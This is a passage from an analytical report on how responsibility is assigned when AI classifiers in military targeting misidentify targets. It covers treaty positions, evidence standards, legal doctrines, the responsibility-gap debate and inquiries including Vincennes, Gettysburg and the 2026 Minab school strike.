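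Russia and the United States answer that existing law suffices because it already forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to verify their targets, whatever the weapon. Türkiye prefers a document that records where states agree and opposes using it as the basis for a binding treaty. Enforcing a treaty could also be difficult, since an inspector who examined a drone like the Altius might not be able to tell whether its orders in a war would require an operator's approval.

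Opponents of a new treaty have a strong case on the ban on attacking civilians, which a treaty would only repeat. Their case is weaker on the evidence behind a classification, because the Protocol does not explicitly require anyone to test a classifier in local conditions, record its version or check whether operators notice its mistakes. A lawyer could derive these duties from Article 57, but another government's lawyer could decline to. A binding instrument that required only "context-appropriate" control would not settle that disagreement, but even a non-binding one could help if it listed the tests.

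States that want binding rules could also negotiate outside the convention, where no single country has a veto. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines was negotiated this way. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its members, but the states that build the most advanced ones might not join.

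### From each requirement to its evidence

The evidence in the right-hand column is a suggestion, since few of these rules specify any.

| Requirement | Evidence that would show a force met it |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify the target (Article 57) | A log of the checks the crew made, the checks still available and the time each would have taken, including one source independent of the classifier |
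| Treat doubtful people as civilians (Article 50) | The local probability, the exact meaning of the label, and a threshold that a named commander set before the attack |
| Cancel the attack if the target proves not to be military (Article 57) | Trials in which contrary evidence arrives late, with the time the crew took to stop |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (Directive 3000.09) | The share of planted errors that operators rejected, and proof that they had the time and authority to reject them |
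| Realistic testing (Directive 3000.09) | Results from sites the developers never used, with decoys, reported by type of target and surroundings |
| Operators understand the system's limits (Directive 3000.09) | Operators' decisions on known contacts at high and low scores, compared with how often those scores were right |
| Relevant people understand the outputs (British policy) | Operators' explanations of what a given score means in the area where they work |
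| Monitoring for changes in environment, data and use (Directive 3000.09) | Regular checks of random contacts, including unflagged ones, and a record of what staff did when error rates moved |
| Senior review (Directive 3000.09) | A dated approval that names the algorithms, targets and environments, or a written reason for the exemption |
| Well-defined uses (NATO) | A list of permitted sensors, targets and conditions, and a log showing that each mission stayed within it |
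| Limits on target type, area and duration (Red Cross proposal) | Limits entered before launch, and a track that shows where and when the weapon was active |
| Context-appropriate human judgment and control (expert group's draft) | No agreed test; states would first have to say who must be able to decide what, and with how much time |

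## Finding out who is responsible after a wrong classification

After a wrong classification, investigators can check whether people met their duties only if somebody saved the evidence at the time. Suppose the warship in the earlier example fired on the small boat that its systems rated 95 percent likely to be hostile. It was a fishing boat, and all six people aboard died. A useful record of the decision might look like this:

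| Record | Entry for this boat |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | The full radar track and 140 seconds of infrared video |
| Software version | 4.2, installed nine days earlier |
| Score | 0.97, corrected to 95 percent for local traffic |
| Threshold | 90 percent, set by the task group's commander, with a date and a reason |
| Screen | "Hostile, 95 in 100", with the video one click away |
| Time available | 200 seconds, of which the operator used 140 |
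| Other evidence | No answer to two radio calls; a warning flare ready but not fired |
| Decision and reasons | Operator fired, saying "closing fast, no answer" |

The score means little without the other entries. To find out whether version 4.2 gave this boat 0.97, engineers have to run the saved data through the same version again, so the supplier has to keep old versions.

Investigators also need a copy of the screen as the operator saw it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* describes a hypothetical chatbot that tells a commander there are no civilian buildings near a target, but warns that nobody has confirmed this by hand. A log that stored only the chatbot's conclusion would omit the warning the commander saw. An operator with 200 seconds can't type out reasons, but a recording of the crew's conversation is usually enough.

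### Four people the same record could point to

The log above doesn't show who was at fault. That depends on what investigators find next:

| Further finding | Whom it points to |
|---|---|
| The supplier's own trials showed that version 4.2 often mistook fishing boats with nets on deck for armed boats, and it didn't tell the navy | The developer |
| The test report approved the software for small boats, but the trial included only 12 fishing boats, all of them moored | The tester, and the official who accepted the report |
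| The commander lowered the threshold from 98 to 90 percent because too many boats were waiting for a decision | The commander |
| The video showed nets and unarmed people for a full minute, and the operator never opened it | The operator |

Several of these findings could be true at once, and each can change how another should be interpreted. An operator who ignored the video may seem less careless if the log shows 14 other boats on the screen in the same minute, and investigators would then need to find out why the commander gave one person that much work. Even if the software had classified all 12 moored boats correctly, the trial would have supported only the claim that its error rate was below about 22 percent, so the tester should have warned the commander against relying on the 95 percent figure.

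If investigators find none of these things, and the boat kept coming after the operator fired the flare, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The navy had accepted that some boats rated 95 percent hostile would be harmless, as this one was.

### What one error shows, and what forty cases show

One harmless boat misclassified at 95 percent, like the oil drum in the mine-hunting example, is weak evidence against the system but doesn't show that the figure was wrong. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 percent chance that the software is overconfident and is right only 75 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent. An error is five times as likely if the software is overconfident, so one error raises that chance from 10 to 36 percent, which is a good reason to examine more cases.

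Suppose the navy has 40 cases in which the system reported 95 percent and somebody later established what the boat was. If the 95 percent figure were accurate, the system would make about two errors. It would make four or more by chance in about one such set of 40 cases in seven, so four errors would be little evidence that the figure was too high. It would make eight or more in only about one set in 1,400.

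A series of cases can also help locate the fault. If seven of the eight errors came from the 12 cases after the update to version 4.2, and one from the 28 cases before it, investigators should start with the update. If the errors were spread evenly across versions but came mostly from one area, the tester or whoever set the local correction would have more to explain.

The series of cases an inquiry examines has to include some that ended well. If the inquiry looks only at sinkings that caused a scandal, it will find that the software was wrong every time. The series should also include boats the crew decided not to attack.

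Whether a decision was sound doesn't depend on how it turned out. An operator who skips the flare and the video and happens to sink a hostile boat has made the same mistake as one who skips them and sinks a fishing boat. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient did badly, even though the doctor had the same information in both cases. A navy could reduce this bias by giving reviewers the record without the outcome, mixed with records of similar decisions that turned out well.

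### Five forms of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean several things in law, and a person or a body may be responsible in one sense and not in another.

| Form | Who answers | What somebody has to show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The country | Its forces broke international law | Compensation, an apology, guarantees against repetition |
| Command | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Conviction |
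| Individual criminal | Whoever committed, ordered or helped the crime | A forbidden act and a guilty state of mind | Conviction |
| Disciplinary | A member of the armed forces | A breach of orders or duty, for which carelessness may be enough | A reprimand, loss of command, a court martial |
| Developer | The supplier | A defect, a false statement or a broken contract, and no legal immunity | Damages, loss of the contract |

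State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual, but lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law if its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. States sometimes pay compensation without admitting legal liability. The United States did so in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner.

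Command responsibility requires a crime by somebody other than the commander. If an operator honestly believed that a fishing boat was hostile, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander was directly guilty of a crime, for example by ordering attacks that the commander knew were unlawful.

Developers of American weapons have strong protection in US courts. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. The supplier in our example, which hid its trial results, would fail the last condition but might still escape liability. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of passengers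 on the Iranian airliner sued both the government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system, and an appeals court rejected their claims because they arose from combat. In practice, a navy has more power over its suppliers through contracts than victims have through the courts.

### Is it reckless to accept a known error rate?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians "intentionally". Its general rule on intent covers people who mean to cause a result or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read this as requiring near certainty. An operator who fires after seeing a 95 percent probability that a boat is hostile believes that it probably is, so an honest mistake of this kind doesn't meet the test.

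Recklessness is a lower standard. A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead. Continental European lawyers use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a harmful result as possible and accepts it. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (Bo, 2021) examines whether the crime of attacking civilians can cover people who knowingly take such risks with autonomous weapons. The answer matters because many people who deploy these weapons will know that civilians may be killed, though few will want that to happen.

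There are legal arguments for and against treating reckless attacks on civilians as war crimes. Additional Protocol I, which contains the rule for cases of doubt, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Red Cross commentary on it defines that word to include recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had directed the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. Opponents answer that the Rome Statute uses "intentionally" instead, and that courts must read criminal laws narrowly. They also fear that commanders would face prison for ordinary mistakes of war.

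The US military has taken a narrow view of what counts as a war crime. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, General Joseph Votel said that the term "war crime" was usually reserved for intentional acts. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. US military law allows convictions for negligent killing, so some prosecutions are possible even under this narrow definition.

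A commander who authorises one attack on a target that a classifier reports at 95 percent accepts a 5 percent chance of error, but one who authorises 100 such attacks should expect about five errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4 percent. The second commander could seem to *know* that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events, and so to meet even the stricter test.

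This argument is too broad, because it would also apply to any general who plans a long campaign, knowing that some attacks will hit the wrong people. The commander also knows only that some attacks will go wrong, not which ones, while the crime concerns a particular attack directed at civilians. Still, it would be strange if a policy became harder to punish because it spread the risk over many people.

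A commander's decision to accept an error rate should be judged by the alternatives they passed up, more than by the rate. Suppose a three-minute check of each target would cut wrongful attacks from five in 100 to one. Skipping the check for 100 targets saves five hours and leads to about four more wrongful attacks. That risk was hard to justify if nothing urgent filled those hours, but it may have been justified if missiles were already in the air. If the best available analysts would have been wrong ten times in 100, using the classifier reduced the danger. The officers who said that Lavender's known error rate of about 10 percent was acceptable would likewise have to justify the checks they didn't make.

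A rule that punishes commanders only for risks they knew about doesn't cover a commander who never asked for the error rate. The doctrine of command responsibility partly addresses this by including commanders who "should have known", but it applies only to crimes by subordinates. A disciplinary duty to read the test report before setting a threshold would be simpler to enforce.

### Whether some errors leave nobody to blame

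*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its usual name. People normally answer for a machine because they can foresee and control what it does, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that blaming them for that behaviour would be unjust, so society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

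In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody can fairly be blamed for the deaths they cause. He holds that somebody must be able to answer for each death in a just war, and he considers three candidates. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose the target. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense because it can't suffer.

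Both arguments depend on how unpredictable the machine is. Nobody could have foreseen that version 4.2 would misread this particular boat, but a navy can freeze the software, test it on hundreds of boats and learn how often it misreads fishing boats. A commander who accepts that error rate is choosing to accept a risk, much as with an artillery shell that sometimes lands wide. The gap in responsibility is wider if the software changes every week, or if the navy uses it somewhere nobody has tested it.

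M. C. Elish (2019) thinks the more likely danger is that the wrong person gets blamed. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if the operator had little control. This protects the system and its designers. A Pentagon official's statement to CNN, reported by Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, shows how easily this could happen. The official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", and not within the software. The official is right that software can't be responsible, but the statement leaves out the people who built, tested and bought the tool.

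Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer two conditions for keeping people responsible, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They call them tracking and tracing:

- Tracking requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The navy's reason for sparing a boat is that the people aboard are civilians. A classifier that responds to the shape of the hull but not to nets on the deck does this badly.
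- Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. A commander who believes that 95 percent means certainty does not qualify.

These conditions are useful because they don't require anyone to approve each shot. They are also hard to measure, and one well-informed official could formally satisfy the second condition even if the operator understood nothing.

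Other philosophers reply to Sparrow that armed forces can close the responsibility gap by assigning duties in advance. Marcus Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, argues that military organisations already divide responsibility among superiors and subordinates, and can divide it between developers and commanders in the same way. In the small boat example, the developer would have a duty to report known weaknesses, the tester to list the conditions tested, the commander to justify the threshold and the operator to make the checks that time allowed. Each person would know their duty and could be blamed for neglecting it, even if they could not have foreseen the particular error.

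Such duties can't cover everything, because everyone may perform them and the boat may still turn out to be harmless. The people harmed would then mostly need an explanation and compensation, which a state can provide without proving that anyone was at fault. The more serious weakness is that an organisation can assign a duty to someone who lacks the time, information or authority to perform it. That person would then be formally responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent, which is the problem Elish describes.

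### Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg

Three official inquiries show how investigators have explained real misidentifications. The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Recordings from the ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain it was descending towards them, and some took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

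Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the equipment had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to misread correct data. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, criticised the large screens for not showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. The crew's memories were sincere but wrong, and investigators would have had nothing else to rely on without the recordings.

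In the Patriot cases of 2003, by contrast, the crews believed a wrong classification. A British inquiry examined one of these cases, the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado and its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the soldiers had learned little in training about recognising false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well. These findings suggest that responsibility lies mainly with the people who set the criteria, wrote the procedures and planned the training.

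The cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024, while defending an aircraft carrier against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. It fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. One crew ejected before a missile destroyed their jet, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

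Two systems should have prevented this. One sends aircraft a coded signal that friendly ones answer, and the other, a datalink called Link 16, shares positions between ships and aircraft. Both had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a false belief that they were working contributed to the error, and that the ship's observers thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

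If friendly aircraft answer the signal 98 times in 100 and enemy missiles never do, silence multiplies the odds that the target is a missile by 50. If faults block half of the friendly answers, silence only about doubles those odds. A crew that doesn't know about the faults will overestimate the odds that a silent target is a missile.

The Navy's investigators held the captain responsible. They judged his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but accepted that earlier decisions outside his control had limited him. They also said that people at several levels could have prevented the mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" from the captain's crew and poor cohesion in the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of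 the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, according to The War Zone.

Elish's claim fits this case only partly. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk, and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system. But the Navy blacked out the names and punishments in the published report, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the penalties matched the causes or fell only on the people most directly involved in the firing. A senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." A new captain took over the ship in January 2025.

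None of the three inquiries published a probability from a classifier. They show how investigators treat labels, displays and broken equipment, but not how they would judge an operator who acted on a reported probability of 95 percent.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 dead. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a later Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite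 images, it was inside the base until a wall separated them some time between 2013 and 2016.

News organisations and a UN-backed fact-finding mission attribute the strike to American Tomahawk missiles. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. By mid-October it had not published the report, although officials said the work had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times reports that advisers to the defence secretary intended to hold the report until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included measures to force the report's release.

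The investigators' findings are known only from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Many outlets have repeated their account, but that doesn't confirm it. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but entered them in a system that wasn't linked to the database planners used for targeting, which still listed the site as military. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the order for a massive opening assault left less time to check targets. It also reports that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

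If this account is right, AI contributed to the strike because people trusted it to make a check that it didn't make. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that this doesn't show that software chose the school. There is also no public evidence that a classifier labelled an image of the school as a military building. The reported error was an outdated database entry, which even a perfectly calibrated image classifier would not have corrected unless somebody had used it to check the entry against recent pictures.

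Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may be true, but staff at Central Command reportedly expected the software to catch stale intelligence. If they did, and Palantir expected the staff to catch it, nobody was checking for it. Assigning that duty in advance would have been easy. According to a source cited by Bloomberg, the company has since built tools that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

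The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd. The United States denies this. Reasonable grounds are enough for an investigation, but to convict anyone, a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, including proof of what particular people knew.

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that Pentagon investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. To answer, they would need the date of each image, the warnings on the screen, the time each reviewer spent and any instructions staff had received about what Maven checks. If the published report left out those records, the role of AI would remain as uncertain as it is now.

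### The inspector general's findings on civilian-harm review

The United States had been building a system for investigating such mistakes. A 2022 Pentagon plan set out 133 actions under 11 objectives to prevent and respond to civilian harm. On 13 May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to finish.

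Several of the gaps concern the evidence an inquiry would need after a wrong classification:

| What the plan called for | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| Standard language for levels of certainty | The Joint Staff put standard terms into its doctrine, which is advice, but set no common confidence level for identifying a target |
| Minimum standards for assessing civilian harm | The guidance has no standard list of questions to answer or sources to consult |
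| A common database of civilian-harm incidents | The Army stopped paying for it before delivery |
| Training to challenge mistaken identifications | The Army reopened a school for this in 2023, but lost the money for its instructors |

Without a common level of certainty, one command could accept 70 percent as a positive identification while another could require 95 percent. The Joint Staff objected that the plan had called only for standard terminology, not for defined levels. That is a fair reading of the plan's text, but without defined levels, commands could still apply different ones.

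The missing database also matters because investigators can't assemble a series of 40 comparable cases if each command stores its cases in its own way. The inspector general wrote in the main text that the database was on track for first use in October 2025, but reported in an appendix that user testing had found it unusable.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the inspector general's recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law on civilian harm. He said the department already complied because it had named a responsible official and its Civilian Protection Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official to oversee a working policy, and left the recommendation open. Just Security notes doubts about the political independence of the inspector general's office after the previous inspector general was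 dismissed, but a bias towards the administration would more likely have made these findings milder than harsher.

The evaluation doesn't explain Minab, because the evaluators gathered their evidence between October 2024 and September 2025, before the war, and examined neither AI nor any single strike. Joint Staff and command officials told them that cutting staff and money would increase the risk of misidentified targets and civilian deaths, which is an informed warning rather than a measured effect.

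The Intercept (2026) reports that the findings came out the day the top US commander for the Iran war said his forces had no way to corroborate certain reports of strikes. According to a new report described in another Intercept article in July (2026), the Pentagon had scrapped the database and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. An assistant could help reviewers search records more quickly, but its developers would need past cases with reliable answers to test it on, and the cancelled database was meant to store such cases.
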